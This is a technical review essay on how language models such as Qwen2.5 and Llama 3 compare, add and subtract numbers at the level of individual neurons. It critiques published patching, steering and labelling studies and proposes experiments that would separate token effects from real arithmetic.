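To find the neurons, the researchers estimated the effect of each of the 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs. They kept the 12, six in each MLP, that ranked in the top 20 both when the first number changed and when the second did. All 12 act at the second number's last digit, so a search limited to the end of the prompt would have missed them.

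The causal tests used 400 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt contained 99 and 61, and the second contained 12 and 61. When the size component of 99 was inserted at the 12 in the second prompt, the model answered 12, treating the first number as the greater one and copying it from the prompt. The swap worked in 94% of cases.

Swapping both size components at the second number worked in 81% of cases when the first number had changed and in about 95% when the second had. The swap was much less effective when the researchers kept the 12 neurons at their old values. The neurons therefore carry much of the comparison from the size components to the answer. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim the model needs these neurons, since it may have other ways to reach the same result.

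### Could Qwen's neurons be comparing digits?

The answer token can't explain these results. In the example, neither prompt normally leads to the answer 12, so the swap could not have carried over a tendency to write it. The layer-15 neurons also give the same signal for many pairs with different answers.

A more plausible alternative is that the neurons compare only the operands' tens digits. In the causal tests, both numbers always had two digits and differed by more than 10, so their tens digits always differed. A neuron that compared only those digits would have been right every time. Among all pairs of different two-digit numbers, it would be right 90% of the time and could not order the rest, which share a tens digit.

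The plots of each neuron's activation do include pairs with the same tens digit, but they use only every fourth number from 11 to 99. This gives 506 ordered pairs of different numbers, of which only 38 share a tens digit. The two numbers in each of these 38 pairs are also close in value, so even a neuron that compares whole values might respond weakly to them. A neuron that ignored the units digit could therefore look almost perfect on such a plot.

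The model's perfect accuracy doesn't show whether these neurons compare whole numbers, because single-digit tokenisation lets the model choose its answer one digit at a time. For 47 and 43, the first answer token is 4 whichever number it chooses. The model could compare the units digits later, when it has to write the 7, and might use other neurons to do so.

One result suggests that Qwen, at least, represents a number's size separately from the digits it copies. When the researchers replaced the whole vector at the second number's last digit, the answer often combined digits from two numbers. For example, with 55 as the first number, replacing the vector from 33 with the one from 70 made the model write 30. The first digit was right in 98% of cases, but the whole number was right in only 11.5%. When they replaced only the size component, the figures were 79% and 78.5%. The size component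 therefore affects which number the model chooses without also transferring the last digit of the number it came from, although it could still depend mostly on the tens digit.

The layer-14 neurons that respond to ranges are ambiguous in the same way as the addition neurons labelled with ranges, since the numbers from 30 to 39 are also those with a tens digit of 3. The researchers used three-digit numbers only to study how Qwen represents size, and never tested it on comparing a two-digit number with a three-digit one. The study therefore gives good evidence that these neurons signal which of two numbers of the same length is greater, but not that they compare whole values.

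### Distortions where numbers gain a digit

Numbers of different lengths may need separate tests, because models represent them as further apart than their values suggest. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* measured the distances between the internal vectors for different numbers in six models. It then compared two formulas for the distance between numbers $x_i$ and $x_j$:

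$$|\log x_i - \log x_j| \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\log x_i - \log x_j| + B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is 1 if the numbers have different digit counts and 0 otherwise. The second formula matched the order of the measured distances better in every model, at both 10 and 100, and in every layer chosen for the main analysis.

The table shows how much the extra term improved the match, measured by the average gain in rank correlation, and the number of tokens on each side of the boundary. The study did not test 1,000, so the last column is inferred from how each tokeniser splits numbers.

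| Model | Tokens, 9 → 10 | Gain at 10 | Tokens, 99 → 100 | Gain at 100 | Tokens, 999 → 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1 → 1 | 0.023 | 1 → 1 | 0.319 | 1 → 2 |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 1 → 1 | 0.032 | 1 → 1 | 0.305 | 1 → 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 → 3 | 0.060 | 3 → 4 | 0.268 | 4 → 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 → 2 | 0.063 | 2 → 3 | 0.279 | 3 → 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 → 2 | 0.035 | 2 → 3 | 0.162 | 3 → 4 |
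| Phi-3.5 mini | 2 → 3 | 0.087 | 3 → 4 | 0.476 | 4 → 5 |

One passage in the study states that the token count changes at 100 in every model, but the study's own token counts show no change in Llama 3. An extra token therefore can't be necessary for the distortion, but the study suggests that it makes the distortion stronger. The results at 10 fit this suggestion, since the two Llama models have the smallest gains there, but at 100 they have larger gains than Mistral, Gemma and Qwen.

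A change in the first digit could also produce the pattern. The test around 100 used numbers from 70 to 130, which start with 7, 8 or 9 below 100 and with 1 from 100 up. As a control, the study tested numbers from 130 to 170 and found very little jump at 150, but all of those numbers start with 1. A control at 200 would be more informative, because the first digit changes there while the digit count and token count stay the same.

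The distortion also appears in the models' answers. The four most capable models correctly picked the larger of two numbers at least 99.9% of the time, but they were more confident when the numbers had different digit counts, even at similar ratios. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average gap between the logits of the two options was 8.39 for these pairs and 7.77 for pairs with equal digit counts.

To test for a causal effect, the study shifted Llama's vectors along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. At layer 5, this changed the logit gap by 0.62, about 70 times as much as a shift in a random direction. At layer 16, where the distortion is clearer, the change was only 0.02. A clear distortion in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the comparison relies on it there. The study did not run this test on Qwen, where the comparison neurons are in layers 14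 and 15.

### What a comparison neuron should do at these boundaries

A neuron that tracks which number is greater should give the same signal for 98 and 103 as for 38 and 43. Simpler rules based on tokens fail on different pairs, depending on the tokeniser. The table shows which number each rule would pick:

| Pair | Greater number | First token, Qwen2.5 | Token count, Qwen2.5 | First token, Llama 3 | Token count, Llama 3 |
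|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38, 43 | Second | Second | Tie | Second | Tie |
| 43, 47 | Second | Tie | Tie | Second | Tie |
| 98, 103 | Second | First | Second | Second | Tie |
| 998, 1003 | Second | First | Second | First | Second |

Qwen2.5 splits 98 into 9 and 8, and 103 into 1, 0 and 3, so a neuron that compares first tokens would compare 9 with 1 and treat 98 as the larger number. In Llama 3, each of these numbers is a single token, so the same kind of neuron would not make this error until 1,000. There, 1003 becomes 100 and 3, both smaller than 998. A neuron whose signal reverses at 100 in Qwen2.5, or only at 1,000 in Llama 3, is probably comparing tokens. A neuron that tracks magnitude should behave the same way at both boundaries in both models.

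A model could also combine the rules by comparing lengths first and then, if they are equal, comparing digits from left to right. People can compare written whole numbers this way, and it always works. Neurons that carried out the full procedure would be doing a real comparison, even though they worked with digits. To tell them apart from neurons that track magnitude, researchers could measure the signal's strength as well as its sign. The pairs 93 and 98, 98 and 103, and 103 and 108 have the same difference and almost the same ratio, so a neuron that tracks magnitude should respond about equally to all three.

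A neuron that responds somewhat more strongly to 98 and 103 could still be comparing magnitudes, because its input may already be distorted at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. Llama's logit gap is larger for pairs with different digit counts, even though its token count doesn't change at 100. A reversed signal would be much clearer evidence against magnitude comparison than a stronger one.

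## Tests that separate an operation from its number tokens

A pair such as 98 and 103 helps test comparison neurons because a neuron that tracks magnitude should respond to it differently from one that tracks tokens. Addition and subtraction neurons need similar tests. A neuron that matters for 150 + 80 = 230 could be tracking the operand tokens, the answer token or the addition. The table shows how each kind of neuron should react when this prompt changes.

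| New prompt | Stays the same | Changes | Operand-token neuron | Answer-token neuron | Addition neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 − 80 | Operands | Operator, answer | Same | Changes | Changes |
| 140 + 90 | Operator, answer | Operands | Changes | Same | Same if it tracks the sum |
| 300 − 70 | Answer | Operands, operator | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Word problem that adds 150 and 80 | Operands, answer | Wording | Same | Same | Same |
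| 150 + 80, with 150 split into 1 · 50 | Values, answer | Operand tokens | Changes | Same | Same |
| Copying the number 230 | Answer | Task | Changes | Same | Changes |

Only 300 − 70 and the copying task can distinguish an answer-token neuron from an addition neuron that tracks the sum. Most published experiments have used the other kinds of change.

### Changing the operator

Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons separately for each operator and compared the top 200 in each layer. On average, the neurons on both of two operators' lists made up 54% of those on either list. They call this overlap relatively low and state that roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique. But if two lists of equal length overlap by 54% on this measure, they share about 70% of their neurons:

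$$\frac{2 \times 0.54}{1 + 0.54} \approx 0.70$$

Most neurons that matter for one operator also matter for another. By comparison, two lists of 200 neurons picked at random from one layer of Llama 3 8B would share only 1.4% of their neurons.

The overlap was much lower in the digit-position study by Baeumel and colleagues, where addition and subtraction shared 9% to 20% of their top 100 neurons per layer. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Baeumel and colleagues ranked neurons by how sharply they distinguish pairs of operand digits, whereas Nikankin and colleagues ranked them by their effect on the answer.

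Neither figure shows whether the neurons track an operation, because changing the operator also changes which answers occur. With operands from 0 to 300, half of all sums are above 300, but no difference is, so a neuron that only helps to write 450 would matter only for addition. The last digits of the results also differ in the prompts without carries that Baeumel and colleagues used. If the possible digit pairs are equally common, 18% of sums end in 9 and 2% end in 0, and these percentages are reversed for differences. Neurons that help to write particular digits could therefore rank differently for the two operations.

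A high overlap is equally ambiguous, since a shared neuron might write the answer or do a step that both operations need. If the shared neurons mostly wrote answers, we would expect the overlap to grow in layers closer to the output. But in Baeumel and colleagues' lists, the overlap for the hundreds digit fell from 45% in layer 20 to 0% in layer 24. This is only weak evidence against the answer-writing explanation, because the lists may contain few neurons in the later layers.

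### Holding the answer fixed

Combining two comparisons can give more information than using one. The prompts 150 + 80 and 150 − 80 share their operands, while 150 + 80 and 300 − 70 share the answer 230. A neuron that is equally active on 150 + 80 and 300 − 70, but not on 150 − 80, probably tracks the answer. One that is equally active on 150 + 80 and 150 − 80, but not on 300 − 70, probably tracks an operand. A neuron that is active only on 150 + 80 may be tracking addition.

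The test needs more than one set of prompts, because a neuron that responds to 150 only after a plus sign would also be active on just one of the three prompts in a set. With operands from 0 to 300, 231 additions and 71 subtractions have the answer 230, so this answer alone provides 16,401 matched pairs. The test should also include sums with other answers, to rule out a neuron that responds to every plus sign.

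A test can almost never change the operator while keeping the operands and the answer fixed. Addition and subtraction give the same result only when the second operand is 0, and a model can solve 150 + 0 by copying the 150.

Single-digit tokens let a researcher change the sum without changing the first answer token. For example, the answers to 150 + 80 = 230 and 150 + 90 = 240 both start with the token 2. At "=", a neuron that only helps to write this token should respond equally to both, while one that tracks the whole sum should respond differently.

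A neuron that responds when the answer is 230, whether the problem is addition or subtraction, may still do arithmetic. For example, the model could treat 300 − 70 as adding a negative number and use the same neurons for both operations. The matched-answer test can therefore identify neurons that are specific to one operation, but it can't show that the others only promote the answer's tokens.

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* reports the closest published experiment, which patched whole MLP layers between prompts with the same operator and different operands. The prompts' answers differed in one condition and matched in the other, as in 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The table shows the share of the total MLP effect that came from MLPs in the second half of the network at the last token.

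| Model | Different answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, with numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA trained further on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |

The effect of these MLPs dropped when the operands changed but the answer didn't, which suggests that they mainly carry the result. If they mainly carried information about the operands, their effect should have persisted. In GPT-J, the layers with the largest effect at the last token were 19 and 20 when the answers differed, and 14 to 18 when they matched. This fits Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that layers 14 to 18 build the sum and later layers read it.

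The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The study used the same effect score as Nikankin and colleagues later did. When both prompts have the same answer, and patching multiplies its probability by $x$, the score becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(x + \frac{1}{x}\right) - 1$$

For $x = 1.2$, the score is about 0.017. When the answers differ, a patch that multiplies one probability by 1.2 and divides the other by 1.2 scores 0.2, about 12 times as much. Expressing each effect as a share of the total partly corrects for this difference, because the same formula applies to all the MLPs. But when the answers match, the formula still shrinks small effects much more than large ones, so part of the drop may come from how the score is calculated.

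Both prompts in a pair used the same operator, so the experiment also can't separate the result of an operation from the answer token. The study also compared the sum and the product of 11 and 7, but this changed the answer as well as the operator. No published study appears to have combined the two comparisons for single neurons.

### Changing the wording

Naganna and colleagues looked for arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. They kept the operands, operation and answer fixed while presenting problems in ordinary notation, as Python code and as word problems. A neuron that depends on one format should matter only in that format, while neurons that track either the number tokens or the operation should matter in all three.

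For each format, the team estimated every neuron's effect with a fast approximation, then patched the 2,000 best candidates in each layer and kept the top 200. In Llama 3 8B, they found 733 to 803 neurons per operator that all three formats share. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved most of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them sharply reduced it.

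The team then used these neurons to repair mistakes. They looked for problems that a model solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong in ordinary notation. At the last token, they replaced the shared neurons' activations in the failed run with those from the successful run.

| Operator | Failures repaired in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | More than 97% |
| Multiplication | 80% to 85% |
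| Division, from word problems | About 90% |
| Division, from code | Varied, and fell when more neurons were included |

Naganna and colleagues reached the figure for addition and subtraction by choosing the shared neurons from the top 50 or so in each layer. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen neurons fixed almost none of the failures. They conclude that the formats use the same neurons and that most failures come from how active those neurons are.

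The repairs are strong evidence that the neurons carry what the model needs to answer correctly. This could be the answer itself, because the successful run and the repaired run end in the same token. If the successful run has computed 230 and its late neurons promote that token, copying their activations would repair the failed run even if none of those neurons performs addition.

This explanation is plausible because many of the copied activations came from layers where the answer was already readable. In Llama 3 8B, probes could read the answer with more than 50% accuracy from layer 19 onwards in all three formats, and the team studied neurons from layer 16 to the end. Copying only the activations from layers 16 to 18 would be more informative. If that still repaired most failures, the neurons would probably be supplying information that later layers turn into the answer.

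### What the labels add

Naganna and colleagues also labelled the shared neurons with the heuristics of Nikankin and colleagues. These are the most common kinds of label for addition in Llama 3 8B:

| Format | Result pattern | Result modulo | Result range | Operand pattern | Operand range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notation | 808 | 596 | 387 | 222 | 167 |
| Code | 800 | 606 | 389 | 226 | 96 |
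| Word problems | 758 | 558 | 411 | 292 | 175 |

The model has only 784 shared addition neurons, so the 808 result patterns must be labels rather than separate neurons. For example, a neuron with the templates ".6." and ".64" probably counts twice.

In this model, 79% of labels for ordinary notation describe the result. In Llama 3.2 1B, the figure is 56% for ordinary notation and 44% for word problems. The dominance of result labels is therefore not a general feature of how these models add, and may depend on how well a model can do arithmetic.

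For addition in Llama 3 8B, 54% of the neurons had the same set of label families in all three formats, compared with 5% after the researchers shuffled the labels among neurons. For the other operators, agreement was 20% to 25%, compared with about 1% to 2% after shuffling. The team takes this as evidence that the neurons play the same role in every format.

Some agreement between formats on result labels is likely because of how the method assigns them. A neuron that is equally active on all additions can get a result label from its output direction alone, and since that direction is the same in every format, the label would be too. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because it also breaks the link between a neuron's labels and its output direction.

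Operand labels are a fairer test because they are based only on the activation, but they seem less stable. The number of operand-range labels falls by 43% from ordinary notation to code, compared with 1% for result patterns. These totals don't show how often individual neurons change labels. Repeating the agreement test with operand labels alone would show whether the neurons respond to the same inputs in each format.

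### Steering the answer

Removing neurons shows that they matter, but steering their activations can show more precisely what they affect. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) steered activations to change answers while keeping the prompt the same. For example, they changed the answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137.

They first used activation patching to find 320 neurons in Llama 3 8B that matter for addition. Setting all of them to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while removing 320 random neurons had no noticeable effect. They then trained a linear classifier to read each digit of the result from these neurons' activations. The classifier was more than 90% accurate, and they used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit.

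To change a final 6 to a 7, the team set the 50 most important neurons for 6 to zero and the 50 most important for 7 to their average activation on problems whose results end in 7. They did the same for the other digits, using 100 neurons for the hundreds.

| Model and operation | Digit | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | Units | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, addition | Tens | 68.1% |
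| Llama 3 8B, addition | Hundreds | 39.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | Units | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, addition | Units | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | Units | 42.3% |

For subtraction, the team searched for neurons again and changed the top 150. The hundreds digit was hardest to change when the result was below 200, where fewer than 3% of attempts succeeded on average.

Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked in 95.2% of cases, but changing it to a 4 worked in only 29.9%. Changing 9 to 0 worked in 99.4%, although these digits are the furthest apart in value. These success rates fit the circular number codes that other researchers have found, in which the ten digits sit on a circle and 9 and 0 are neighbours. They fit less well with ten separate groups of neurons that each write one digit.

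Du and colleagues also tested the labelling method of Nikankin and colleagues on their own 320 neurons. With labels for single result digits only, the method labelled 66 of them, about a fifth. Yet the classifier could decode those digits from the neurons together. Many neurons may therefore contribute to a digit without being most active for it, and a threshold on top activations would miss them.

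None of this shows that the neurons add. Increasing their activation should turn 136 into 137 even if they only promote tokens that end in 7. Two of the neurons the team presents as clear examples are also in layers 28 and 30, close to the output. Steering corrected 213 of 388 wrong units digits, but the team had to know the right digit to do it.

In five cases where changing a digit had often failed, the team also altered neurons tied to the operands' last digits, and success rose by 2 to 13 percentage points. The gain was small in three of the five cases, but it suggests that the operand neurons influence the result, which fits better with neurons that take part in the calculation.

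Researchers could separate the explanations by steering an operand instead of the result. Suppose they change the neurons that represent the second operand in 120 + 16 and 120 − 16 so that these neurons represent 17. If later neurons combine the operands, the sum should rise from 136 to 137 and the difference should fall from 104 to 103. Neurons that only promote an answer digit would push both answers towards the same digit. Researchers could also take neurons found using addition problems and steer them during another task, such as copying 136. If the copy becomes 137, the neurons help to write numbers in general.

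### Changing the tokens but not the number

With open models, researchers can split an operand into different tokens without changing its value. Llama 3's tokeniser normally encodes 150 as one token, but a researcher can supply it as two tokens, 1 and 50. A neuron tied to the token 150 should then become inactive, and one tied to the token 50 may become active. A neuron that responds to the operand's value should change little if the model combines the two tokens into the number 150.

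The test is informative only when the model still solves the problem. Otherwise, an inactive neuron may just mean that the model failed to recognise the number. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct handles long numbers that are split into tokens in unusual ways, so it would be suitable for this test.

A simpler version uses leading zeros. Llama 3 has separate tokens for 63 and 063, so 63 + 100 and 063 + 100 differ only in their first token and have the same answer. Commas improve accuracy on longer sums, but numbers this small don't take commas, and researchers have not used them to study single neurons. Spaces between digits would also change the tokens, but the model might read 1 5 0 as a list.

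Another test is to replace numerals with number words. As described above, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* did this in GPT-J, and half of the top output components in one layer stayed the same. Many of these components therefore don't depend on particular digit tokens. But they may still help the model write a number in any form, like the Llama-7B neuron that promotes "8", "eight" and "acht". The experiment used only numbers up to 20, so it gives little information about how a model combines tens and hundreds.

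### Using the same answer without arithmetic

A neuron tied to the answer token 230 should contribute whenever the model is about to write 230, even if the prompt contains no sum. In the GPT-J study, most of the components that ranked highest for arithmetic ranked lower when the model only had to find a number in the prompt.

A weakness of that comparison is that the answer already appears in the prompt, so attention heads can copy it to the end. The MLPs may then contribute less, and even a neuron that helps to write numbers after a calculation might have little effect. The study's comparison with factual recall avoids copying, but its answers were words such as "France", so the tokens differed.

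A better comparison would use facts whose answers are numbers. The atomic number of gold is 79, which is also the answer to 50 + 29, and neither prompt contains 79. There are 118 elements, so a researcher could match each atomic number that the model recalls correctly with several sums and differences. A neuron that only promotes the token 79 should affect the answer whenever it is 79, while one that combines operands should affect the answer only in the arithmetic prompts.

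Dates could serve the same purpose, but they need more care. Llama 3 splits a year such as 1984 into 198 and 4, so a sum with the answer 198 would share the date's first token, although the date has nothing to do with the quantity 198. If a neuron labelled "result between 190 and 200" mattered equally for both, its label would be wrong. No published work appears to test arithmetic neurons on either kind of fact.

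### Comparing with a shuffled baseline

The experiments so far change the prompt or the model's activations, but researchers should also check how often a label would fit by chance. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found that many common scores for neuron descriptions fail a basic check because they don't change after massive changes to the labels. A high score of this kind is therefore not evidence that a label is right.

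*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis. Researchers apply the same method to $B$ randomised versions, for example models with random weights or data with shuffled labels. If $m$ of these score at least as high as the real model, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}$$

With 20 randomised versions, the lowest possible value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

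The result of a shuffle test on an arithmetic neuron depends on what is shuffled. Suppose a neuron's activation rises with the first operand and ignores the second, and a researcher tests the label "result between 500 and 600" on all pairs of operands from 0 to 300. The label fits 5,151 of the 90,601 prompts. If the researcher shuffles the activations across all prompts, the expected score is about 0.06. The unshuffled activations score about 0.31, because large first operands often lead to large sums. The result would look highly significant even though the neuron ignores the second operand.

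Shuffling only among prompts with the same first operand would solve this problem. It preserves the link between the neuron's activation and the first operand but breaks the link with the second. The neuron in the example would still score about 0.31 after this shuffle, so its label would no longer look significant. The researcher would then repeat the test, shuffling only among prompts with the same second operand. A label that describes how the operands combine should score clearly above both shuffled baselines.

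A baseline in Baeumel and colleagues' digit-position study has a similar weakness. They compared the activations of their units circuit in Llama 3 8B on prompts with the same pair of units digits. In layer 15, the average similarity was 0.84, compared with 0.72 for random prompts. But prompts that both contain 7 + 1 share their operand digits as well as the result digit, so either could explain the higher similarity. Comparing 7 + 1 with 3 + 5 would keep the result digit and change both operand digits.

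### Changing only the tokeniser

A neuron found in Llama 3 but not in Gemma 2 may reflect the tokeniser, but the models also differ in size, architecture and training data. The clearest test would repeat the neuron search in models that differ only in how they split text. If tokenisation determines what the neurons need to compute, models with multi-digit tokens should have neurons for all three digits of the result at "=", while models with single-digit tokens should have them mainly for the first digit.

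Experiments on small models trained from scratch show that tokenisation can change what a model learns. Baeumel and colleagues found this with probes when they varied the input and output tokens separately. Fu and colleagues compared two tokenisers on sums of six-digit numbers. One split each number into two groups of three digits, and the other gave most numbers their own token. Only the model with three-digit groups learned embeddings from which a probe could read a number's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. This experiment examined embeddings, so it doesn't show how individual neurons would differ.

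Altıntaş and colleagues have released fourteen models that could be searched for arithmetic neurons, though no one appears to have done so. Each model uses a different existing tokeniser, but all share the same architecture, initial values and training dataset. Each has about one billion parameters, excluding embeddings. The tokenisers include those of Gemma 2 and Qwen3, which split numbers into single digits, and those of Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o, which split them into groups of three.

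The comparison would be imperfect because the tokenisers also differ in vocabulary size and in how they split ordinary words. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, so models whose tokens contain more text trained on more text. The models may also be too weak at arithmetic. Altıntaş and colleagues left most maths tasks out of their tests because models of this size performed inconsistently, but they included 20 simple questions that most of the models could answer.

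A search for the important neurons could start with one-digit sums such as 3 + 5 = 8, which the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 tokenisers split in the same way. If those neurons already behave differently in the two models, the difference must come from what the models learned during training, because the number tokens are the same. For longer sums, the search would use only problems that both models solve and would cover every position where a model writes part of the answer.
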